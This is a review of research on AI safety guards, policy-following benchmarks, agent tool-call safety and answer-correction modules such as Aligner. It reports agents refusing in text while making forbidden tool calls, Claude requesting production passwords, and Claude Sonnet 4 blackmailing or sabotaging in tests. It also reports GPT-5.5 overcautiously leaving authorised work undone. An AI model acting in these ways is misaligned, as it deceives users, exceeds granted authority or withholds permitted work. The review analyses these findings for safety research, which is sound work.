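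*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports a better result for a guard that checks web agents' actions against written policies. The guard was trained on four domains and tested on a fifth, with each of the five held out in turn. Accuracy averaged 90.8% on the unseen domains, against about 93% on familiar ones. The paper interprets the small drop as evidence that the guard does not rely on shortcuts specific to one domain. However, the test cannot detect reliance on a pattern common to all five domains, and policies from another source might not share that pattern.

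### Rules that depend on other rules

Real policies have exceptions. A clinic might forbid dosage advice except to verified clinicians, and require a source whenever the patient is a child. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether guards can handle such rules. Language models wrote 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The first policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third has a similar structure but uses an invented framework of concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it has already learned about safety.

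A guard has to name every violated rule and no others. The table shows how often it got the whole set right.

| Guard | Given | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
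| DynaGuard-8B | One rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

This measure is strict. The conversations violate about six rules on average, and a guard that named only five of six would score zero for that conversation, even though it would have blocked it correctly. The low figures mean that an operator can't rely on gpt-oss-safeguard's account of which rules a user broke, which matters if different violations have different consequences. They don't mean that it lets 98% of violations through.

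The large gain from checking one rule at a time shows that gpt-oss-safeguard can apply most rules individually but makes more mistakes when it has to combine them. Part of the gain arises because the evaluators had already picked out the parts of the policy relevant to each rule. An operator would have to do the same, and then run about 29 checks per conversation.

Zhang and colleagues also found that, when rules were independent, models often erred by matching a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the speaker was rejecting the idea. When rules had exceptions, models tended to apply one because a single phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out.

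### Eight domains, nineteen guards

Most guards in use still have built-in categories. *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared as *PolyGuard*, tests these guards against the rules of particular industries. The researchers collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including finance, law, education and cybersecurity, and extracted over 1,000 rules with the help of GPT-4o. They then had models with little safety training write texts that broke each rule, and used further prompts to produce harmless texts on the same topics.

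The table gives F1, in percent, for some of the 19 guards.

| Guard | Social media (messaging) | GDPR | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 66.4 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 61.2 | 32.7 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 13.8 | 81.6 |
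| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 46.7 | 50.9 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 51.8 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 38.7 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |

Kang and colleagues designed the set to be balanced. If about half the items in each domain are unsafe, flagging everything would give an F1 of about 67, so many of these scores are poor. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 has the most even scores across domains, but this is misleading because it did about as well as random guessing. It caught about half the unsafe items in every domain, and about half of what it flagged was safe.

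Performance varied just as much between categories of risk within a domain. Kang and colleagues conclude that newer models in a series cover more kinds of risk but can get worse at common ones. From Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 4, F1 rose from 49.7 to 62.1 in the messaging domain but fell from 64.4 to 6.0 on violations of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Operators who upgrade a guard should therefore retest it on their own rules.

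Some low scores may come from a difference between a guard's built-in policy and the benchmark's, rather than from a misunderstanding of the text. One advantage of the benchmark is that Kang and colleagues trained none of the 19 guards.

### A games platform's own rules

Roblox, an online games platform with many young users, has rules that few other companies share. They cover tipping, promotional offers, political figures and attempts to move a conversation off the platform. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) turned these rules into a benchmark, RobloxGuard-Eval, in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. Policy experts labelled the benchmark's 2,872 exchanges, of which 892 break a rule.

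| Guard | F1 on BeaverTails | F1 on RobloxGuard-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 87.3% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 66.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 84.8% | 55.5% |
| BingoGuard | 86.4% | 25.9% |
| NemoGuard | 77.6% | 23.6% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.7% | 3.5% |

Four guards that do reasonably well on BeaverTails fall below 30%. Much of the drop must come from differences in policy, since a general-purpose guard isn't designed to flag a mention of a politician. But Llama Guard 3's F1 of 3.5% implies that it caught only about 2% of the violations, even though a third of the violations concern illegal or regulated goods, terrorism, or hate speech. Roblox may define these categories more strictly than other companies do, or the team may have run the guard in a way that didn't suit it.

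Roblox made both the benchmark and the top-scoring model. A comparison by Nandwana and colleagues suggests that the model does well mainly because it trained on the benchmark's rules, although they present its score as a sign that it can adapt to new ones. Nearly half of the model's 384,000 training examples are synthetic. The team produced these by giving a language model a policy document with all the safety categories and having it write prompts to test them. Without this data, F1 on RobloxGuard-Eval fell from 79.6% to 20.3%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which was not among its training sources, the model scored 70.3%, below Llama Guard 3's 79.4%.

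### Specialist vocabulary

In specialist fields, a guard may also fail because it misinterprets technical terms. Choi and colleagues give the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction applied to an asset's value to allow for risk, and hiding it can mislead investors. A written rule against misrepresentation would not help a guard that interpreted "haircut" literally.

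The training data for the guard model ExpGuard includes harmful requests that GPT-4o wrote around 2,646 technical terms in finance, medicine and law, taken from Wikipedia. ExpGuard was compared with WildGuard on the ExpGuard paper's own test set, and was also retrained without the specialist data.

| | F1 on prompts | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 77.4% |
| ExpGuard without specialist data | 85.3% | 92.0% |
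| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 92.7% |

ExpGuard beats WildGuard by 8.9 points on prompts, and its specialist training data accounts for 8.0 of them. On responses it leads by 15.3 points, but the specialist data accounts for only 0.7, so nearly all of that lead comes from something else, such as the rest of the training data or the training method. ExpGuard's averages on public benchmarks were close to WildGuard's, so specialising did little harm elsewhere.

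The 8 points may overstate the benefit in a real bank or hospital. The same process produced the specialist training data and the test set, so ExpGuard could partly be recognising GPT-4o's way of writing such requests. Experts checked only the finance labels. These experts were team members with banking experience, and they agreed closely with the language models' labels.

ExpGuard also has a built-in policy, which may not suit every organisation. One of its harmful prompts asks how to give an enema using a solution meant for intravenous infusion, and the accompanying explanation refers to the dangers if an untrained person does it. Another asks how to select a jury to exclude people with diverse viewpoints, although, according to its explanation, lawyers normally try to choose favourable jurors. A hospital or a law firm might want different labels for such requests, but ExpGuard returns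 only "safe" or "unsafe" and doesn't accept their rules as input.

### One guard per domain, or one for all

The case for specialist guards rests on accuracy and speed. *BARRED* argues that generic guards miss the requirements of particular tasks, while prompted language models are inconsistent on borderline cases and expensive to run. According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that the model can take too much computing power and time to run on everything.

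Getting labelled data is the main obstacle, because an operator needs more of it each time the rules change. *BARRED* generates it from a description of the task and a few unlabelled examples, and has several models debate whether each label is right. This reduces the manual labelling needed for retraining, but the operator still has to retrain and retest.

The argument for a single policy-reading guard is that an operator can change the rules in hours and write different ones for each product. *DynaGuard* (2025) supports this with leading results on established benchmarks and on unseen rules in DynaBench, the same team's test set. The deletion test and *SafePyramid*, both from outside that team, gave less favourable results, though Li and colleagues were promoting a competing guard. Large general models provide better evidence. GPT-4o beat every guard from outside Roblox on Roblox's rules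 and every guard that Li and colleagues tested on PolicyGuardBench.

On RobloxGuard-Eval, GPT-4o scored 13 points lower than the guard trained on Roblox's rules. The gap is a rough estimate of what an operator loses by using a capable general model instead of training a specialist, and it comes from a company reporting on its own product. An operator with stable rules and heavy traffic may find the gain worth the cost of the data, but if the rules change every month, a specialist could be out of date before it has repaid that cost.

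The two can also work together. TechInformed reports that OpenAI recommends using lightweight filters for most traffic and the reasoning model for selected cases. The filter must then forward anything that might break a rule, because the reasoning model never checks messages that the filter wrongly clears. A filter trained on general harms would probably clear the dosage question in the children's game, so the reasoning model would never apply the game's carefully written rule.

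## From answering questions to using tools

When an assistant can use tools, a safety module has to judge a tool call as well as text. A call consists of a tool's name, the arguments the model fills in, and the permissions under which it will run. A text guard works out its label from a prompt and a response. For an action, the label depends on more:

label = *g*(*h*, *a*, *A*)

Here *a* is the proposed call, *h* is the record so far, including the results of earlier calls, and *A* is the authority that the user and operator have granted. In the online shop, the same £40 refund call is correct if the kettle was faulty and wrong if the shop has already refunded that order. Which case applies may become clear only halfway through the job, when the assistant looks up the order. A guard model built for chat may also be unable to read the tool's schema, the description of its arguments.

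Most research on the shift from answering questions to using tools examines the main model's refusals rather than separate safety modules. It is still relevant to modules, because developers train the main model to refuse using collections of harmful requests and replies similar to those they use to train modules.

### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests five open models on 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request has three versions: plain chat, chat with tools available, and chat with tools plus the kind of pressure used in jailbreaks. This gives 384 harmful requests per model to compare across versions. Twenty fixed rules determine whether a tool call is forbidden, including one that flags calls asking for protected health information. The rules flagged only 1.4% to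 3.4% of benign runs with tools, so false alarms explain little of the result.

The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden call after a chat refusal | Same, under pressure | Forbidden call where the model had not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% | 41% |
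| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% | 14% |

Qwen refused three-quarters of the harmful requests in chat, but made a forbidden call on 52% of the same requests once it had tools, and on 66% under pressure. Llama refused about as often in chat but made less than half as many forbidden calls, so a chat refusal rate is a weak guide to how a model will act. Some caution did carry over, as the last column shows. Every model made forbidden calls less often on requests it had refused in chat than on the others, and Llama's rate on the refused requests was less than half its rate on the rest.

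The chat and tool versions differ in wording as well as in access to tools. The tool versions name specific tools, which may have encouraged calls. Some chat refusals may also have reflected a lack of access rather than an objection. When asked to fetch a student's records, Llama replied only "I can't fulfill that request", which is true of any model without access to them.

A low rate of forbidden tool calls can also be misleading. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were forbidden. It used tools on 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so it looks safe largely because it seldom uses tools.

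Sometimes a model refuses a request in writing but makes the forbidden tool call in the same turn. When a user asked Gemma to "quietly pull" a patient's record, it replied that it could not do so without a proper access request, but called the record tool with protected information switched on. An output guard that read only the reply would have missed the call. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found the same pattern in six larger models. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The study scored the final message, after all the calls, so some of these models may have fetched private data and then declined to share it. That would still be unauthorised access, though less serious than sending the data to someone.

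### The weakened refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models. Earlier research had linked refusal in chat to a single direction in a model's activations. They estimated it for each model from the mean activations on harmful and benign chat prompts:

*r* = (μ_harmful − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_benign‖

The refusal signal for a prompt is the size of its activations along *r*. The signal was weaker with tools than without them in every model except Llama. In all five models, a weaker signal predicted a forbidden call, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86.

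To test whether the weaker signal causes forbidden calls, Gupta and colleagues reran the harmful prompts with tools, but set the signal to its value on the matching chat prompt. This prevented 13% of the forbidden calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen, 34% in Command R and 90% in Gemma. In most of these cases the model made no call, rather than a safer one. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were forbidden. The signal therefore seems to influence whether a model makes a call more than which call it makes.

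Gemma's high figure is based on only about 40 forbidden calls. The low figures are also inconclusive. Llama's signal had hardly fallen, so there was little to restore. Removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more chat requests, so the direction cannot be a simple measure of refusal in those models. Several directions or layers may carry the rest of the signal.

A probe that relied on this signal alone would be a weak detector. If its scores for positive and negative examples were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.86 would correspond to a recall of about 21% at a 1% false-positive rate.

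### Apparent risk and actual permission

A module for tool calls also has to let permitted work through, even when it looks dangerous. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, test both requirements by varying how risky a task looks separately from whether the agent may do it. They start with a harmful task and use language models to write three variants with the same tools and a similar workflow. For the online shop, the four versions might look like this:

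| | Looks routine | Looks risky |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | Refund a faulty kettle | Erase a customer's whole record after she has made a verified request |
| Unauthorised | "Sync" the customer list to an outside address | Steal customers' card numbers |

An agent that reacts to alarming words will fail on both the authorised erasure and the unauthorised "sync". The benchmark has 1,000 such families, with 4,000 tasks in total. Yang and colleagues used it to test 14 models and three agent harnesses (programs that manage a model's tool use). The table shows seven of the 17 results.

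| System | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed | Routine-looking unauthorised tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

GPT-5.5 blocked nearly all the unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed fewer than a third of the authorised tasks that looked risky. Kimi K3 blocked just as many of these actions and completed twice as many of the tasks, so an agent can be this safe without leaving so many authorised tasks undone. SmolLM3-3B completed almost no tasks but scored 78.7% for safety because it was also too weak to do much harm.

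Excessive caution, rather than a lack of ability, probably explains many of GPT-5.5's original failures. Yang and colleagues tested a separate 14-billion-parameter model that rewrites an agent's stated reasoning before the agent chooses its next action. With this module, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the authorised tasks that looked risky and still blocked 99.5% of the covert harmful ones. The module is much smaller than GPT-5.5, so it is unlikely to have supplied missing skills.

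The absolute figures are less certain than the large differences between systems, because a language model simulated the tools and language-model judges scored the results on a four-point scale. The judges' helpfulness scores were within one point of people's scores 91.0% of the time, but one point can separate a pass from a fail.

The harness can change the result even when the model stays the same. OpenClaw raised GPT-5.5's completion of authorised tasks that look risky to 36.6% without reducing its safety on the covert ones. Harnesses can also weaken safety. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-5.2 alone complied with 2% of direct harmful requests, but with 20%, 24% and 72% inside three science agents. Two other agents made little difference to the rate.

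### The case against refusal

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusal is the wrong basis for making agents safe. Their argument has four premises:

1. Harmful text is harmful in itself, while the harm in an action lies in the relation between the authority it uses and the authority the user granted. An action is within bounds if auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*.
2. The granted authority *A* is absent from the model's input, so training cannot teach the model to respect it.
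3. Refusal is all-or-nothing, but safe action requires a limit on scope.
4. A refusal score records only whether the model refused and whether the request was malicious, so it cannot measure scope.

They conclude that action safety "cannot be installed in weights" and that a mechanism outside the model must check each tool call against what the user has authorised.

The premise about where harm lies is right for actions such as refunds and deletions, but the contrast with text is too sharp. A command to delete user 7731 contains no offensive words, and only the surrounding facts show whether it is legitimate. The right label for text can also depend on who is asking and under what rules. For example, the clinic and the children's game need different answers to the same dosage question.

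The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the model never receives its limits. Li and Zhao say models overstep because the input doesn't state their authority, and they cite *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark they helped to write, as evidence. But in the benchmark's tool-selection test, each model received a document that stated its limits in plain language. Ten leading models still failed on 45% to 67% of requests, mostly by choosing tools they did not need. *FORTIS* concludes that models treat stated limits like "advisory text". This is a good reason for outside checks, but it means the models had the information and failed to follow it. The scoring is strict, because it counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as excessive, even if the document did not forbid it.

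Yang and colleagues' results also count against the claim that training cannot teach permission. Across ten systems, their reasoning module raised completion of authorised tasks that looked risky by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and safety on covert harmful tasks by 5.4. Its only inputs were the instruction, the names of the tools, the earlier steps and the agent's current reasoning, so it evidently learned something about permission from that record. However, GPT-5.5's safety across all four task types fell from 99.4% to 95.5% with the module. The module's training tasks were also constructed in the same kind of way as the test tasks, so it may perform worse elsewhere.

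Li and Zhao are right about cases where the record lacks the information needed to decide. If two refunds look identical to the model and only a staff database shows which one a manager approved, training cannot teach the model to tell them apart. Either the system must give the model that fact, or a component with access to the database must make the decision.

Refusal is all-or-nothing only when the model rejects the whole request. A model can also refuse one call and make a narrower one, for example opening only the customer account it needs instead of every account. If it refused every call outside *A* and continued with the rest, its refusals would enforce the limit on scope. Li and Zhao's proposed outside check similarly permits, narrows or escalates each call. Their objection therefore applies more to training models to reject whole requests than to refusal itself.

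The premise about measurement holds, because a refusal score doesn't measure whether an agent stayed within its limits. Suppose two assistants both issue the correct refund, but one opens a single order and the other exports the entire customer database to find it. The request was benign and neither assistant refused, so a refusal score rates them equally. To detect the difference, an evaluator must inspect the calls and their arguments, as Gupta and colleagues did, or the resulting changes, as Yang and colleagues did. The premise doesn't show that refusal training is useless.

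### The case for refusal training

The simplest argument for safety training comes from comparing the standard Qwen model with its "uncensored" version. The standard model handled 97.4% of the covert harmful tasks safely, compared with 66.4% for the uncensored one. If the two differ mainly in safety training, that training greatly reduces harmful actions. However, the standard model also completed 53 percentage points fewer of the authorised tasks that looked risky.

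Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested whether refusals in text can teach a model to withhold a tool call. They trained seven open models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 ordinary requests with helpful answers, none of which involved tools. They then gave each model a tool that fetches web pages and tested it on different harmful requests. In three models, the share of harmful requests that led to a call fell sharply, by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral Nemo, 54.8 in Hermes 3 and 19.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. All three still used the tool on at least 94.9% of benign requests.

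The other four models lost some or all of their normal tool use. Two stopped calling the tool on benign requests, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, with the same settings, so better tuning might help. The tool could only read pages, so the results may not extend to tools that move money or delete files.

The content of the training text may matter more than whether it includes actions. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied tests in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced this only to 15%. Adding explicit ethical reasoning to the responses reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations without tool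 use, in which users asked for advice on ethical dilemmas and the assistant explained its answer, brought the rate close to zero.

This is strong evidence that text training can change actions. It is weaker evidence about permissions, because blackmail is wrong whatever authority a user has granted, while whether a refund is wrong may depend on that authority. Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, mainly tested its smaller models. They also found that adding tool definitions to chat-based safety training helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

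Developers can also train on actions themselves. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), 84% of the safety gained this way survived later training for helpfulness. Carrying the gains to new tasks may be harder. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares agents that imitate a safe teacher with agents that imitate an unsafe one, in settings that include a simulated quadcopter and customer-management software. Both learned the training tasks about equally easily, but the agents with the safe teacher had considerably more trouble on new tasks. The paper attributes this to the complicated ways in which the safe way to do a task depends on the task. For instance, knowing a safe route to one destination may be little help in avoiding hazards on the way to another.

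### Attempts and effects

If a filter blocks a forbidden call, an evaluator could count the run as a failure by the model or a success for the system. The two need separate measures:

attempt rate = runs in which the model issues a forbidden call / all runs

effect rate = runs in which a forbidden change takes place / all runs

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested models in a simulated bank whose rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums to get round the limit. It measured attempted violations in a version of the bank that blocked forbidden transfers (the attempt rate) and completed violations in a version that let them through (the effect rate). On prompts that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 70B had an attempt rate of 82% and an effect rate of 41%. Without tools, it never gave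 advice that broke the rules.

Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to unsafe actions that the bank's controls stopped. The figures cannot show this, because the 41% comes from the version of the bank that stopped nothing. If the model had behaved the same way in both versions, the two rates should have been about equal. But in the paper's example, when asked to move $2,000, the model tried one large transfer in the version that blocked unsafe actions and two $1,000 transfers in the version that didn't. An evaluator therefore needs to record both attempts and effects in the same runs.

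Cartagena and Teixeira tested blocking more cleanly by running the same scenarios with and without a layer that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' results. Under neutral instructions, the layer reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points in the six models. It made no detectable difference to how often the models attempted forbidden calls, though the test could have missed a change of less than about 10 points. In one run, Claude recognised a manipulative prompt, reasoned that the tools had their own access controls, and requested four production passwords and keys. The controls blocked the requests, which would have succeeded in a system without them.

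The attempt rate shows how much a system depends on its filter. Suppose two shop assistants have the same effect rate of one forbidden refund per 1,000 requests. The first attempts two and the filter stops one, while the second attempts 100 and the filter stops 99. If an update to the refund tool disables the filter, the first will make two forbidden refunds per 1,000 requests and the second will make 100.

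Neither rate shows whether an agent did its job. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) notes that an agent that avoids harm on its own outcome-based measure may have continued safely, refused or failed. A low attempt rate also doesn't rule out harmful text. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, Mistral 7B called the web tool on only 7.8% of harmful requests, but gave harmful answers to another 59.5% without calling it.

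## Correction modules and their transfer between models

A filter can only block an unsafe answer or action, which leaves the user with a refusal or nothing, while a corrector is meant to replace it with a better one. Since a corrector needs only the query and the draft, one corrector could in principle work with any upstream model, including models released after it was trained. Ji and colleagues made this claim for Aligner based on their tests with 11 models.

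### How Aligner learns to correct

Each training example has a query *x*, an original answer *y*ₒ and a corrected answer *y*꜀. Ji and colleagues collected about 27,000 queries from sources that included PKU-SafeRLHF, user-shared chatbot conversations, and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. Eight open models wrote the original answers: three Alpaca, three Vicuna and two Llama 2 chat models. GPT-4 then wrote about 43% of the corrections, people wrote 27%, and Llama2-70B-Chat wrote 7%. The other 23% are probably original answers that the team kept unchanged because they already met its principles. The team instructed GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat to make as few changes as possible, and none if the answer was already harmless.

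The corrector is an ordinary language model, fine-tuned to minimise

*L*(φ) = −E[log μ_φ(*y*꜀ | *y*ₒ, *x*)]

where μ_φ(*y*꜀ | *y*ₒ, *x*) is the probability that a corrector with parameters φ gives to the reference correction after reading the query and the draft. The only change from standard fine-tuning is in the input, which now contains the draft and an instruction to make it more helpful and harmless.

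Before this stage, the corrector goes through a warm-up on examples whose target is the original answer, so it learns to copy an answer before it learns where to change it. Ji and colleagues tried warm-up sets of 2% to 50% of the training data and found that warming up improved the final corrector, but that the best amount was hard to determine. They trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

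### A bound that does not cover new models

Ji and colleagues also give a mathematical justification for the loss. Let π_θ be the upstream model. The probability that the whole system outputs *y*꜀ is a sum over every draft *y*ₖ that the upstream model might write:

π′(*y*꜀ | *x*) = Σₖ μ_φ(*y*꜀ | *y*ₖ, *x*) π_θ(*y*ₖ | *x*)

No term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as the single term for the draft in the training triple:

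π′(*y*꜀ | *x*) ≥ μ_φ(*y*꜀ | *y*ₒ, *x*) π_θ(*y*ₒ | *x*)

Taking negative logarithms and averaging over the training set gives

−E[log π′(*y*꜀ | *x*)] ≤ −E[log μ_φ(*y*꜀ | *y*ₒ, *x*)] − E[log π_θ(*y*ₒ | *x*)]

The left side is the loss of the whole system on the reference corrections. The first term on the right is the corrector's training loss, and the second does not depend on the corrector. Training the corrector therefore lowers an upper bound on the system's loss.

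That limit guarantees almost nothing for an upstream model that did not write the drafts. Suppose a draft has 80 tokens and the model that wrote it assigned them a typical probability of 0.5 each, so the whole draft has a probability of about 10⁻²⁴. A model with a different style might assign each token a probability of 0.05, and the draft about 10⁻¹⁰⁴. Even with a perfect corrector, the inequality guarantees only that the second system will produce the reference correction with a probability of at least about 10⁻¹⁰⁴. The guarantee for the first model is also weak, but it is 80 orders of magnitude stronger.

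A hypothetical corrector could repair every draft written in the style of the eight training models and turn all other drafts into nonsense. Its training loss could be as low as possible and the inequality would still hold, but it would fail with every new upstream model. The loss includes no drafts from other models, so only experiments can show whether the corrector transfers.

There is nonetheless a reason to expect some transfer. Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Aligners*, represent a language model's response to a query by a score

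*s*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + Σₖ θₖ *T*ₖ(*x*)

where *f* is the content, each *T*ₖ is a style such as politeness, and θₖ is the model's tendency towards that style. Content is hard to learn because it requires a great deal of knowledge. A corrector for style *k* only has to add *T*ₖ(*x*) to whatever score the upstream model produced. If different models share the same styles, a correction learned on one should work on another.

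This assumes that a bad answer needs a change of style rather than new facts. Ngweta and colleagues' results are consistent with a method with that limit. With Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, as the corrector, GPT-4 preferred the corrected answer to the base model's draft in 82% to 86% of cases for helpfulness and 73% to 76% for ethics, but only 50% to 57% for factual accuracy. Aligner's gains on TruthfulQA were also small, averaging 4.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

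### Three new models out of eleven

Eight of Aligner's 11 test models had contributed to its training data. Six had written original answers, and GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat had written corrections. GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Beaver-7B had not contributed. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter Aligner's net win rates for harmlessness, with averages calculated from the published results.

| Upstream model | Role in the training data | BeaverTails | HarmfulQA |
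|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models (average) | Wrote original answers | 25.5% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat (average) | Wrote corrections | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 9.3% | 7.0% |
| Claude 2 | None | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Beaver-7B | None | 12.0% | 6.0% |

All six results for the new models are positive. Each test used 700 questions, so the standard error of a net rate is at most about 3.8 points, and the gains of 6.0% and 7.0% are each weak evidence on their own. Together, the six results make it very likely that the corrector helps models outside its training data.

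GPT-3.5 and Beaver-7B gained less than the average of the six models that wrote drafts, but this does not necessarily mean that Aligner transfers badly. Some of those six had far more harm to remove. Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, gained 47.0% on BeaverTails and 70.7% on HarmfulQA. Beaver-7B did have safety training, so the two smaller Llama 2 chat models are a closer match for it. They gained slightly less than Beaver-7B on BeaverTails (7.4% and 10.3%) but much more on HarmfulQA (22.1% and 28.6%).

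Claude 2's large gains are harder to interpret. Correction more than tripled the average length of its answers, from 26 to 90. Ji and colleagues also describe GPT-4 refusals that scored low on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that Aligner improved by adding information. Evidently, a refusal with an explanation can be rated more harmless than a bare refusal, although neither gives dangerous help. If Claude 2's short answers were mostly refusals, much of its gain may have come from added explanations. Added length cannot explain every result, because Aligner shortened Beaver-7B's answers from 121 to 101 on average, and the corrected answers still beat the originals more often than they lost to them.

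The test questions were less new to the correction module than the models were, because two sources of its training queries, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, share prompts with BeaverTails. Ji and colleagues removed duplicates within the training queries but report no check for overlap with the 700 test prompts. HarmfulQA is a better test of new questions, because ChatGPT generated its questions and Ji and colleagues do not name the dataset among their sources. GPT-3.5 and Beaver-7B gained least on HarmfulQA.

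### Where the headline gains come from

Aligner's headline gain in helpfulness, 68.9%, combines 82.5% on emotional conversations with 55.2% on dialogue summaries. The gains on safety prompts were much smaller, 27.6% on BeaverTails and 16.1% on HarmfulQA. Aligner may also have seen similar emotional conversations in training. Ji and colleagues describe a training set of 4,300 such prompts from the same source as the 1,300 test prompts, but don't make clear whether Aligner was trained on it.

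The 7-billion-parameter Aligner made answers less helpful in three cases, all on HarmfulQA. The net rate was −1.0% for Vicuna-33B, −5.7% for Llama2-7B-Chat and −6.6% for Llama2-70B-Chat, even though all three models had contributed to the training data. The first fall could easily be chance, and the other two are less than two standard errors from zero. The other two sizes of Aligner improved helpfulness for every model. All three sizes made GPT-4's answers on TruthfulQA less reliable, by 0.2% to 1.2%.

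Ji and colleagues tested Aligner's two smaller correctors outside safety, on coding, general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and no upstream model's score fell. Some gains were tiny, such as 0.1% for GPT-4 in mathematics. Ji and colleagues attribute this partly to the corrector's tendency to copy the upstream model's answer when a question is unlike its training data.

A strong upstream model can also revise its own work instead of relying on a separate corrector. When GPT-4 criticised and rewrote its own answers, helpfulness rose by 26.6% and harmlessness by 15.3%. With the 7-billion-parameter Aligner, the gains were 17.5% and 26.9%. On this evidence, the separate corrector improved harmlessness more and helpfulness less.

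### Correctors and newer models

Those results date from 2024, and developers have since replaced nearly all the upstream models involved. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) tested the released Aligner on drafts from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, none of which had contributed to its training data. A panel of three judge models preferred the corrected answer in 89% to 95% of cases, depending on the prompt set. A second panel, of models trained to score answers, preferred it in 73% to 95%.

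Aligner therefore works on drafts from models that were not used in its training, but the test was easy. The three upstream models were base versions, without the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so almost any sensible rewrite should beat their drafts. The judges also agreed only weakly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.28 for the first panel and 0.43 for the second.

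Azmat and colleagues also had ordinary chat models correct the same drafts. Llama 3 8B Instruct had a higher average win rate than Aligner in 11 of 12 comparisons (six sets of prompts and two panels). The comparison is unfair as a test of methods, because Aligner builds on the older Llama 2, but it reflects a realistic choice for a developer, who can either install a trained corrector or give a newer general model a good prompt. Campbell and colleagues similarly found that their trained specialist correctors did about as well as the untuned Granite models they started from.

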